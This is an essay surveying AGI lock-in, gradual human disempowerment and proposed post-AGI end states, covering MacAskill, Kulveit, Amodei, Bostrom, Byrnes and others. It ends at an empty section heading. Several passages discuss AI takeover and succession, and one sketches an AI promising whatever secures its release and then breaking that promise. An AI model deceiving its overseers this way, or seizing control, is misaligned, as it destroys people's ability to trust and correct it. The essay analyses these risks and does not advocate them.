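A country, company or alliance that dominated the world could use AGI to make its constitution last forever, according to MacAskill's summary of *AGI and Lock-in*. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the system control of the army and police, or build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and stop anyone from making disloyal ones. It would keep copies of the system in several places in case of an attack. The working systems might change as they learned, so it would also reload the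 original from time to time to check that their goals were still the same. MacAskill compares reloading the original to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Countries could use the same method to enforce treaties with each other. They would need to verify that all military and police AI on both sides obeyed the treaty, probably by reading the systems' goals from their internal workings. Both sides might welcome this if it prevented a war.

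The method works only if developers can give an AI system a precise and lasting goal, which nobody can do reliably yet. The enforcer also has to be stronger than anyone who wants to break the rules. Perfect copies preserve a text without determining what it means in new situations. An AI from 2040 might have no good answer to whether a mind made by merging two people gets one vote or two, and whoever decides such questions will gradually change what the constitution means.

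In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky counted lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said he had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which makes the argument about lock-in at length.

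### Rulers who never die and subjects who never object

Death has so far limited how long any tyrant could rule. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Drugs that stopped ageing would have a similar but weaker effect. Rule by copies would last only if the copies cooperated, which is doubtful because Stalin had many of his own colleagues shot. The ruler would also have to keep the same goals for thousands of years, and people often change their minds within decades.

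Technology might solve that problem too. If people can edit their own minds precisely, a religious zealot could make it impossible for himself ever to doubt his faith. Some edits would also remove any motive to reverse them, such as making oneself want to obey a particular teacher and want to keep that desire. Digital people could probably do this first, since their beliefs are stored as data, while biological people would need much better neuroscience. Such self-editing matters for the far future mainly if the people who do it also hold power for a very long time.

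Rulers who do die could still choose what their successors want. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems that somebody designs, and a dictator could have them designed to adore him, so he would need no secret police. Even without a dictator, people might build their current moral views into every new mind. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If moral progress works like this too, designing the next generation to agree with us could end it. Making values permanent this way requires designs that stay stable as the minds learn, and either one dominant designer or wide agreement among many. If rival groups make minds with rival values, those values will keep competing.

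### How a temporary lead becomes permanent

A group that takes power may be able to keep it permanently even if it doesn't yet have the technology to do so. For example, a world government might secure itself for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has technology that can preserve a regime for a million years.

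Whether this works depends on how often the regime fails. In the table, as in the example, each period is twice as long as the one before. It takes 17 periods to pass a million years and 27 to pass a billion.

| Chance of losing power in each period | Chance of lasting over a million years | Chance of lasting over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Always 5% | 42% | 25% |
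| 10% at first, then halving each time | 81% | 81% |

So a regime can reach escape velocity without perfect control, but its yearly risk has to keep falling quickly, since even holding the risk at 10% per period requires the yearly risk to halve from one period to the next. MacAskill gives some reasons it might. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once a society had discovered nearly everything. AI advisers would prevent blunders and predict floods and epidemics. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Still, his example assumes the regime survives the early periods, when it would be most vulnerable.

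He thinks an intelligence explosion could create the initial lead, because AI capability would grow so fast that a small gap could soon become decisive. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he adds that a country or company with a short technological lead could claim unowned resources in the solar system. With perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, it could outgrow everyone else without using force. But this would work only if rivals failed to steal or copy the technology and didn't go to war to stop it.

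People in power would probably try to keep it. MacAskill mentions the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In 16th-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. These examples are better evidence that rulers want to entrench their beliefs than that they can. Mary's policy barely outlived her, and Pol Pot, another of MacAskill's examples, lost power in 1979 after less than four years. The crusade did have a lasting effect, but it destroyed a rival sect, which is easier than making one's own religion last.

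### First claims on space

The division of space might last even if nobody tries to rule forever. International relations scholars call a situation *defence-dominant* when territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. If this is true of star systems, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. They might trade some or give some away, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one. Auctioning star systems, for example, would favour whoever was richest when settlement began.

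MacAskill thinks space settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each probe would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build factories and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. But the sun's output in one minute equals tens of millions of years of humanity's energy use at the current rate, so industry would first have to expand enormously in space.

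The robots would also have to build an industrial base from whatever they found and stay loyal to people millions of light years away. And defence would have to stay easier than attack, even with the best weapons that physics allows. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. Nobody knows whether the distances in space would give them a permanent one. If they did, temporary rules for space claims could give people more time to decide how to divide space, but the eventual division would still matter for as long as anyone lived there.

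### Losing control without anyone choosing it

The routes described so far mostly involve someone who wants lasting power or property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without anyone planning it. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Cultural beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out.

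If AI systems can do nearly all of these jobs better and more cheaply, people lose this kind of influence. Firms that keep humans in charge lose customers to firms that don't, and armies face the same pressure. States that rely on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less, and states that rely on taxes from AI companies might do the same. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, and in the worse one, AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food.

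People could use the state to share out the wealth, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process. The process would require AI that can replace people almost everywhere, competition that puts those who hold back at a disadvantage, and voters and owners who fail to protect their position while they still can. It would last because people could no longer strike, refuse to fight or overthrow the government.

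Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, because the scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. He says people respond to what they think AI will do to them, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank, so they may organise long before they lose control. This might cause a political rupture before any technological one. He is right that resistance could change the outcome, and the scenario treats it too briefly. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments, markets and culture could check each other, and explain why they doubt it. Resistance could also have lasting effects, so the objection counts more against their predicted outcome than against the claim that these decades matter.

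### Do effects fade?

Economists have looked for historical events whose effects lasted for centuries. Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, reviewed, replicated and extended seven of their studies. The economists tested, for example, whether the slave trade made people in the worst-hit parts of Africa less trusting, whether farming with ploughs led to more unequal gender roles, and whether medieval hatred of Jews predicts where Nazi violence was worst.

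On a simple average, places one standard deviation more exposed to the historical event differ today by about 0.28 standard deviations. In studies that use natural experiments to isolate cause and effect, the figure is about 0.11. Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate of the share of today's variation that the event explains if nothing else is involved: about 8% and 1%. So these effects can last for centuries, but they are small compared with the effects of everything else that happens.

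Even these numbers may be too high. Neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, which can create false correlations. The seven studies also weren't chosen at random. MacAskill was considering citing them in a book, and the Forethought Foundation paid for the check. Sevilla leaves open whether such effects usually fade, stay constant or grow. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* describes a larger survey, which includes any causal relationship that operated for more than a decade. That threshold is sensible for historians but far shorter than a million years.

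The effects in these studies were also unintended. Farmers used ploughs to grow food, with no plan to shape the gender roles of their distant descendants. MacAskill cites the American founders as a deliberate success, because their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. He suggests those values might last far longer if the US leads in superintelligence and builds them into AI-enforced institutions. But the founders' constitution also protected slavery, which took a civil war to end. Even in one of the best examples of planned influence, the results differed greatly from what the planners wanted.

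Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that such evidence supports *rapid diminution*, meaning that the probability of a long-term effect falls quickly as its size grows. If an effect ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, small effects contribute most of the expected value, but if it is only five times less likely, the largest possible effects do. In Thorstad's example, an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of saving more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and astronomical effects add almost nothing to the expected value.

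A bell curve assumes that huge effects are too unlikely to matter, and Thorstad says it isn't always the right model. Lock-in would produce a different pattern, in which the effects of most actions fade but those of a few that help decide a lasting outcome persist. He also allows for exceptions such as the Space Guard Survey, which spent $70 million mapping about 95% of the large asteroids near Earth. His most conservative estimate is that the survey cost about $7 per future life saved, but this leaves out the one-in-6,000 chance of an impact this century. With that chance included, his inputs give about $42,000 per life. With his highest estimates of the future population, the cost is still far below a cent. His argument therefore shows that most decisions have little lasting effect, but a few decisions about AI could still have a large one.

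### Could anyone tell whether a lasting effect is good?

Even trivial actions can change the far future because they change which people will exist, as Thorstad notes, citing Hilary Greaves and James Lenman. If you hold up traffic for a minute, some couples will conceive different children, who will have different descendants. We have no reason to expect the new people to be better or worse for the world, so it seems reasonable to ignore this effect when deciding whether to cross the road.

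In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves worries more about choices with serious long-term considerations on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, an AI-enforced treaty might prevent a terrible war but also fix the rights of digital minds at the level diplomats found acceptable in 2040. It would be odd to call these considerations exactly equal, because then learning that the treaty also saved a little money would settle the question, which it wouldn't. Even if we were certain that the treaty would last, we might not know whether it makes the far future better or worse.

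Thorstad raises two related problems. One is *washing out*, which Harris explains in *Summary*, a guide to Thorstad's paper, as the possibility that we can't predict the effects that do persist. The other is *option unawareness*, meaning that the actions that would do most for the far future may never occur to us. Both are stronger objections to detailed plans than to trying to avoid an obvious disaster.

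MacAskill replies that people who make an exception for extinction face the same difficulty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Together, these estimates leave only about a 25% chance that it stays empty. So preventing extinction mostly changes who lives there, and anyone who calls that an improvement has to believe that the replacements wouldn't be much better than us. AI takeover raises the same question, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own.

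This is a good reply to someone who confidently works on extinction but thinks nobody can judge the quality of the future. A more thorough sceptic can accept the argument and conclude that we are clueless about extinction too.

Some long-term outcomes are easier to compare than others. People who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to hear opposing arguments. These are fairly good reasons to expect a lasting global dictatorship to be worse than a world with many centres of power. It is much harder to say whether one rule for dividing galaxies would be better than another.

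### How likely does lasting influence have to be?

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, and that most of this reduction will come from things other than extinction or AI takeover. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, reducing the variance by a third would mean moving the chance of the good outcome from 50% to about 79% or 21%. He gives this estimate as his view rather than as the result of a model, and the historical studies don't support a number that large.

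Much weaker assumptions can still support the case for early research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the coming decades include a choice that permanently affects the quality of the future, that research makes the better option 0.1 percentage points more likely, and that the better option is worth an extra tenth of the best feasible future. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible future. Forethought uses a simple model in which the value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by its quality if we survive. If that quality is a tenth of the best feasible, raising the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points would achieve the same gain. If the chance of a lasting choice were only one in a million, the gain from research would be 100,000 times smaller, and the case would rest on a tiny chance of an enormous reward, which many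 people reasonably distrust as a basis for decisions.

A probability of a few per cent therefore seems enough to justify some research, provided the research has a real chance of improving the choice. The evidence probably supports a probability that high. For example, someone might give a 50% chance that AGI arrives in the coming decades, a 20% chance that at least one of these mechanisms then works, and a 50% chance that somebody uses it or that nobody stops it, which multiply to 5%. The 20% is the weakest guess, because no historical study can test technology that doesn't exist yet. Someone who thinks 1% is more realistic would get 0.25% overall.

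## What end states have been proposed?

If some choices made in the coming decades may last, the people making them have a reason to ask what future they want. Many writers have tried to describe what life, or the world, should be like in the end. The descriptions that reach the most people come from the heads of AI companies.

### Cured diseases, cheap energy and free time

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thinks it could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold and so defeat most diseases, though not instantly, because cells still grow at their own speed. Perhaps half of the health benefits would reach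 even the poorest countries within the same period. His "dream scenario" for those countries is growth of 20% a year, which would make their economies about six times larger after ten years.

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman 2025) describes a similar future. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, while people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear but thinks people will find new things to do. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look even more fake to us, and feel just as important to the people who do them.

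This is hard to object to, but *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it doesn't go far enough. Some goods are *positional*, meaning that their value depends on having more than other people. Even if everyone in a city becomes ten times richer, there are still only so many flats overlooking the park, and only one person can be mayor. A healthy, wealthy world also still needs a government, and is probably unstable, because AI that can cure cancer can do much else and somebody will use it to make further changes.

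In *Positive visions for AI*, Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder (2024) accept the point about status. They expect people whose other needs are met to keep playing tough status games, as rich Manhattan socialites do, and say that a liberal should allow this. Their view is reasonable if losing only means being left out socially, but it's less comforting if the winners control the AI systems on which everyone depends.

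The two company leaders differ most on government. Altman mentions it in parentheses, writing that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else. He also wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He asks the world to start discussing the broad limits on how people may use it, but doesn't propose who should enforce them.

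Amodei writes much more about politics, and is much less hopeful about it than about medicine. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because it will help with propaganda and surveillance. He suggests that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI, build military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support it, until its rivals find it better to join than to compete. The result could be an "eternal 1991", in which liberal democracy keeps the dominance it seemed to have won at the end of the Cold War. He explains in less detail how the coalition would stay democratic after winning. A coalition strong enough to impose this plan would also be strong enough to stay in power if its members stopped holding fair elections.

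In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry that governments may stop answering to ordinary people once the economy no longer needs their work, and he expects that AI will eventually be able to do everything. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. Elon Musk had already passed that figure, and Amodei can imagine AI producing personal fortunes well into the trillions. He suggests better data on job losses, progressive taxes and large-scale giving by the rich, but regards all of these as ways to gain time. After that, he hopes AI itself will help people redesign markets. In February, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had ended up in the AI industry, "almost by accident".

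One of the main people behind this picture now agrees with much of the criticism of it. In 2024 he also admitted that he had no clear answer on how people would make a living once AI could do all the work more cheaply. His suggestions included a universal basic income and an economy of AI systems that gives people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding. The second would let AI systems decide what people should spend their lives on.

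### What people would do all day

Amodei worries less about meaning than about money. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He can spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without caring that somebody else is much quicker.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do if both technology and politics had gone as well as they possibly could. People who no longer had paid work could still exercise, learn things and bring up their children, but sufficiently advanced technology would remove the practical reasons for doing these too. A drug could keep you fit without exercise, and a machine could teach your children better than you can. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs *shallow redundancy* and the loss of every practical reason for effort *deep redundancy*.

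He thinks much of value would survive even deep redundancy. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A machine that put the ball in the hole wouldn't help a golfer, whose aim is to get it there by hitting it with a club. Other people can supply purposes too. For example, a friend might want *you* to sing at her wedding, even if someone else would sing better.

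This shows that life in such a world needn't be empty, but it doesn't replace everything that would be lost. A surgeon who gives up halfway through an operation harms the patient, while a golfer who gives up halfway round harms nobody, and many people want their work to matter as the surgeon's does. Laine and Hinder accept that a good future would be shallower than the present in this sense, and they are glad of it. D-Day gave the soldiers who landed in Normandy as strong a purpose as anyone has ever had, but nobody wants another D-Day so that more people can feel that way, and it would be just as odd to keep a disease going so that doctors have work.

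The evidence about people who don't have to work is weak, because none of them lived in a world where nobody's work was needed. Laine and Hinder mention the salons of the French leisure class, upper-class Victorians, the Burning Man festival and rich startup founders in San Francisco. Some of these people did serious work in science or art. But Victorian aristocrats had servants, and people at Burning Man spend a week living on food bought with money earned elsewhere. Retired people may be a better comparison, since they are often happy, though most can look back on decades of work that somebody needed.

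Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Fun Theory*, a series of blog posts finished in 2009, asks what a utopia would have to contain for people to want to live in it. His answer includes challenge, novelty, real effort and real stakes. As people became more capable, they would need harder problems, and the results would have to depend on what they did. Yudkowsky therefore had doubts about the Culture, the rich and peaceful society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. It is run by vast AI systems called Minds, and he complained that the humans had become minor characters in their own civilisation. Amodei ends *Machines of Loving Grace* by praising the Culture's values, which he thinks are close to those in his essay.

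The difficulty with Fun Theory is that keeping life challenging means withholding help that could be given. That is fine for a crossword but not for a seriously ill child, whose parents won't accept that a cure should be withheld to keep life challenging. Someone, or some AI system, would have to decide which problems to leave for people to solve. And if the system could rescue anybody from any failure, people would face real stakes only to the extent that it held back.

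David Pearce, a British philosopher, wants to start by eliminating suffering. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* summarises his view that pain, depression and malaise come from biological pathways that evolution happened to produce and that future people could redesign, for instance by editing genes. He wants minds to move between different degrees of pleasant feeling, rather than stay in uniform bliss, so that feelings still carry information. Suppose that human moods currently range from −10 to 10, and a redesigned person's from 5 to 10. Touching a hot stove might take her from 9 to 6. That drop could be enough to make her pull her hand away, even though she would never feel worse than most people do on a good day.

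The programme has an obvious appeal for anyone who gives a lot of weight to suffering. But some bad feelings seem to be more than warnings. If the same woman's husband died and she went from 9 to 6, many people would think that she hadn't fully grasped what she had lost, or hadn't loved him much. The programme is also limited almost entirely to biology, although the technology would be politically dangerous. A ruler who could edit moods would rather make people content than make the laws fair. Pearce's graded feelings might let people keep noticing injustice, but nobody knows whether people who never felt worse than fairly happy would do much about it. A mistake that spread through the whole population's genes would also be far harder to correct than a bad law.

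### Where humans would fit in

These pictures of a good life leave open how people would live alongside AI. One proposal is that AI should remain a tool. In one scenario from the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* project, developers build powerful tools but hold back from building autonomous agents. A tool might list the treatments for an illness and explain the evidence for each, while an agent would pick one and book the operation. Supporters of tool AI think that making one's own decisions is part of living well, and that people can't work through moral uncertainty if they have stopped making decisions. They therefore think a future in which AI systems run everything, even wisely and kindly, is worse than one in which people run it with good advice.

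The problem is that competition pushes people to hand over decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this pressure could quickly reduce human supervision to almost nothing. He also suspects that people fool themselves by imagining closely supervised AI when they think about safety and AI that works at superhuman speed when they think about economic growth, though the same system probably can't be both.

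OpenAI's figures on research tasks show that AI companies are already building agents, so a tool-only world would now require many firms and governments to give up something valuable at the same time. Some people would rather never build transformative AI at all, but that would need an even stricter agreement. A tool-only world would also raise a moral problem if the tools turned out to have feelings. Byrnes says that even if it would be all right to keep conscious AI systems as servants, some people would disagree and try to set them free.

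A second answer is that humans should merge with AI, so that there is no separate AI to compete with. A mild form of this has already begun, since people rely on phones to remember things and on search engines to find them. More radical versions involve brain implants and eventually uploaded minds. Altman thinks "the merge happens slowly", and expects many people to keep living much as they do now while some choose to "plug in". *Mapping Positive Visions* also describes a more limited kind of enhancement. Gavin Leech observes that most people who use drugs such as antidepressants and weight-loss injections do so to become more normal, not stranger. J. Sanilac recommends becoming healthier, longer-lived and more capable while staying recognisably human.

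Byrnes is very sceptical about merging with AI as an end state, which he says "sounds great, but only if you don't think about it too hard". Neurons are slow and a skull holds a limited number of them, while a data centre can keep growing. The computer part of a merged mind would soon do nearly all the thinking, and the brain might mostly slow it down. Somebody could then build the computer without the brain and outcompete the merged people. Anyone who wants brains to stay in charge therefore needs a way to stop others from building better AI without them, which is the problem merging was meant to avoid. Enhancement looks much more useful as an intermediate step, if it can produce smarter people in time to help decide what comes next.

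### A deal with superintelligence

Some writers assume that AI will end up far more powerful than humanity, and hope the two will agree to divide the universe. Humans would keep part of it, perhaps the solar system or the Milky Way, and the AI systems would take the rest. One galaxy would be plenty on an easygoing view of value. But if value grows linearly with resources, one galaxy offers only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, so nearly everything would depend on what the AI systems did with their share.

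People have the most leverage before they release a superintelligent system, because they can still refuse to build or release it. During the transition, each side might also be able to destroy the other. Later, humans would mostly have to rely on the AI's own interests. It might gain from trading with humans. It might also want a reputation for keeping its word, because it could meet other superintelligences that ask how it treated a weaker partner. More speculatively, some decision theorists think an AI could have reason to respect human interests because of how similar agents elsewhere make their decisions, even if it never had any contact with those agents. Many others reject this.

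The argument from reputation is better than it sounds, because keeping humans around would take so little of the AI's resources. If the AI sees one chance in a million that breaking its promise will later lose it 1% of everything it could have had, its expected loss is one part in 100 million. That is 200 times what it would lose by leaving humans the Milky Way. But this calculation works only if no equally remote possibility favours breaking the promise, such as a future ally who despises anyone that wastes resources on the weak. It also leaves out the early years, when humans live on the planet that has all the factories and power stations. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the expansion of space puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range every year. If sparing the Earth slowed the AI down by a year, it would lose about four times as much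 as it would by giving up the whole galaxy.

The deeper problem is that the deal has to hold after people have lost their leverage over the AI. The US government promised the Black Hills to the Lakota in 1868 and took them in 1877, after prospectors had found gold. An AI could likewise promise whatever it took to be released and then break its promise. *Mapping Positive Visions* argues that people can't trust the promise unless they can read the AI's mind, and that if they could read it well enough, they could probably have built an AI that shared their goals, which would make a deal unnecessary.

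The second half of the dilemma seems too hasty. Detecting a lie is often easier than making somebody honest, so people might learn to check an AI's intentions before they learned to shape them. That would be enough for a short-term deal but not for a permanent settlement, because the AI will go on changing itself, and its sincere intentions today are weak evidence of what its successors will want in a million years. By then, "bargaining" may also be the wrong word, since the AI would make an offer and humans would take it.

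### Handing the world to AI successors

The most radical proposal is that AI systems are humanity's successors, and that it would be no tragedy if they inherited the world. Byrnes names the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Rich Sutton among those who expect a successor species and think this is fine. The idea has some appeal, since every generation hands the world to people who don't share all of its values, and most parents don't see this as a defeat. If AI systems could be wiser and happier than we are, objecting that they are made of silicon might seem petty.

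Many people do object. Most humans presumably don't want to be replaced, and nobody has asked them. People alive at the time would also depend completely on the successors' goodwill. They might live well, as infants, retired people and pets often do because others care about them, but they couldn't insist on it. The whole outcome would depend on the successors having good values and keeping them as they redesigned themselves. Parents face less of this risk because their children are born with much the same social instincts as they were.

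It's also possible that the successors wouldn't feel anything. Bostrom has described a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them as a "Disneyland with no children". Byrnes strongly expects powerful AI to be conscious, but admits that this is controversial, and there is no accepted test to settle it. If he is right, a different danger is that large numbers of conscious minds could suffer.

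Byrnes dislikes the prospect of succession but still works on it. He thinks that once autonomous AI systems of roughly human ability are doing what they think best, biological humans will probably lose nearly all influence within years, whether or not this is a good idea. He is therefore studying how the human brain produces friendship and compassion, so that developers could give AI something similar. He says he would trust such an AI much as he trusts the next generation of humans. This work makes sense as preparation for a succession that may happen anyway, but it's a much weaker reason to bring one about, since the handover would be permanent and people would have to decide on it before they knew what they were creating.

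### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Even people who expect a wonderful future tend to dislike detailed accounts of it. Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, collected descriptions of utopias from existing writing, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He also looked for academics who study how a much richer society might live, and found only a small field rooted in literary criticism.

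Karnofsky thinks utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction and humor from some kind of struggle. They sound homogeneous because any specific way of life appeals to only a few people, so describing everyone as living that way sounds like an order. They sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they couldn't list, so an invented world always seems to be missing something. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. Each sentence in the summary of the novel sounds like an improvement, yet he imagines fake smiles and pressure not to complain.

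The most popular description in his survey was of a world where people are free to do whatever they want if they aren't interfering with anyone else. But the description also included everybody being rich, happy and surrounded by good friends, so its score doesn't measure the appeal of freedom alone. A version without those benefits still came third. A government-centred utopia did very badly, although most respondents were on the political left.

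Single improvements scored far higher than whole worlds. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored at least 4.5. This may be why Amodei's and Altman's pictures are easier to like than most utopias. They are close to what Karnofsky calls the most conservative utopia, which is today's world without cancer, hunger and other things almost everyone wants gone. His opposite extreme is a world in which everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which he says many people see as a dystopia. His favorite option lets people try several of these worlds and change their minds.

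The survey is small, and it measures how people react to a paragraph, not how they would feel after living somewhere for ten years. Karnofsky makes this point when he says that people from a thousand years ago might be horrified by a description of the present. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a future would be bad, but better evidence that nobody can expect the public to rally behind a detailed plan for one. People's own hopes may not be very detailed either. When the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how people think about social issues, asked focus groups to imagine the best possible 2050, several groups imagined AI arriving to solve society's problems.

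Popular single improvements are also weak targets because they can come about in very different ways. A fair treaty could end violent conflict, but so could a world dictator with perfect surveillance or a drug that made everyone docile. Someone who aims only at "no violent conflict" has no reason to prefer the treaty. Describing a future more fully helps, because people then have to say which version they want and who would be in charge of it.

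Some of these proposals need stronger evidence than others because mistakes would be harder to undo. If Bostrom is wrong about the value of games like golf, people can take up something else. But nobody may be left to correct the mistake if supporters of succession are wrong about whether AI systems can feel, and a bad settlement with superintelligence would be almost as hard to undo. Aiming for succession or a settlement would be unwise without far better evidence than anyone has now. Most of the proposals also contain little about how to reach the end state. *Mapping Positive Visions* calls this their most serious gap, since the dangerous period comes before the end state is reached.

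Karnofsky would rather improve the world slowly, through many separate decisions, than design a utopia and build it. This gradual approach has worked fairly well so far, and people can usually abandon an experiment that goes badly. But they could also hand their decisions to AI one at a time, with a good reason each time, and only find out at the end that they can't take back control.

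## What has been proposed for people who disagree about what is good?

Karnofsky's survey suggests that almost any description of a single way of life will put most people off. Some writers therefore propose only rules that would let people with different ideas of the good live side by side, and leave everything else to the people living under those rules.

### Many communities under one framework

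In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick gives a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks not, and offers a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it and fill it with whomever you want, but everyone in it can also leave for a world they imagine themselves. You could make yourself king of a million subjects, but any who wanted to be kings themselves would leave. People would leave any world that offered them worse terms than they could get elsewhere, much as underpaid workers leave for other firms.

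The real-world version is a society of many communities that people can found, join and leave. A minimal state protects people from force, theft and fraud, and enforces contracts. A commune can ban private property and a monastery can ban talking, as long as the members joined freely.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tells a similar story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He starts from the liberal principle that people may do what they like unless they harm others. If "harm" means only violence and theft, the principle leaves out real problems, such as tobacco adverts that lead more people to smoke. Alexander's own example is the open box of donuts that his colleagues kept leaving in the doctors' lounge while he was on a diet. If "harm" includes indirect damage to society, everyone can claim that their opponents' way of life is harmful, and people go back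 to fighting over whom to ban.

In his solution, a wizard discovers an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives set up islands without pornography, libertarians set up islands without business regulations, and dieters set up islands without donuts. A united government called UniGov has the only army. It stops islands from invading each other, polluting each other or broadcasting to people who don't want to listen. It also gives a free ticket out to anyone who asks at one of its embassies, and punishes any island that tries to stop people from leaving.

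Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* groups both ideas with one of MacAskill's own, in which free choice leads the best societies to win out over time. MacAskill's idea seems too optimistic, because people mostly choose what is good for themselves, so a town could be very popular even if its digital servants were miserable.

### Who enforces the right to leave?

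These proposals depend on *exit rights*, meaning a person's or group's secure ability to leave a community and join or found another. Nozick's version protects this ability less than it seems to, since he thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery and so give up the right to leave. Alexander's version protects it better, because UniGov would come and get anyone who wanted to leave.

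But nobody can leave UniGov. Someone who moves from one island to another still pays UniGov's taxes and lives under its army. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* treats this as a general problem, because exit rights need an enforcer who can overrule any community, and people can't have a right to exit from the enforcer. Ordinary states have the same problem. Their citizens limit the damage with elections, courts, and soldiers who may refuse to shoot, but AI systems could replace the soldiers. The enforcer would also need to be stronger than a community with its own superintelligence, so whoever controlled the enforcer could take over everything else. Alexander avoids the problem by having the government set up by a wizard who doesn't want to rule.

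Giving the enforcer a very narrow job could make it less dangerous. An AI system that only had to let people leave would be easier to specify than one that enforced a whole constitution, but it would still have to decide whether a community that cut off a departing member's medicine was forcing her to stay or merely ending a service. *Mapping Positive Visions* also suggests making the framework hard but not impossible to amend, like most constitutions, though it warns that AI could reduce the difference between "hard to change" and "locked in".

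The right to leave also gives rulers a reason to treat people well. Roughly three million people left East Germany before 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop losing doctors and engineers it needed. A government with AI doctors and engineers could let everyone go and lose very little. So if nobody's work is needed, exit rights might still let people escape a bad community, but they would do much less to improve it.

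People also need somewhere to go. Alexander mentions the many Jews who escaped oppression in Eastern Europe by moving to America. But in 1939, Cuba, the United States and Canada all turned away the St. Louis, a ship carrying more than 900 Jewish refugees, and it had to return to Europe. The islands in Alexander's story are also allowed to turn people away, but the capital has to accept everyone. A real framework would need a similar guarantee, and enough land and energy to fulfill it.

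Even without coercion, variety may not last. Suppose one community starts with 1% of the population and doubles every 25 years, while the others stay the same size. It will outnumber all of them together after 175 years. If its members are digital minds who double in number every day, this will take a week. A framework could limit how fast a community's members copy themselves, or how many votes and resources the copies get, but it would then restrict one group's way of life to protect the others'.

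### Children, and minds that never want to leave

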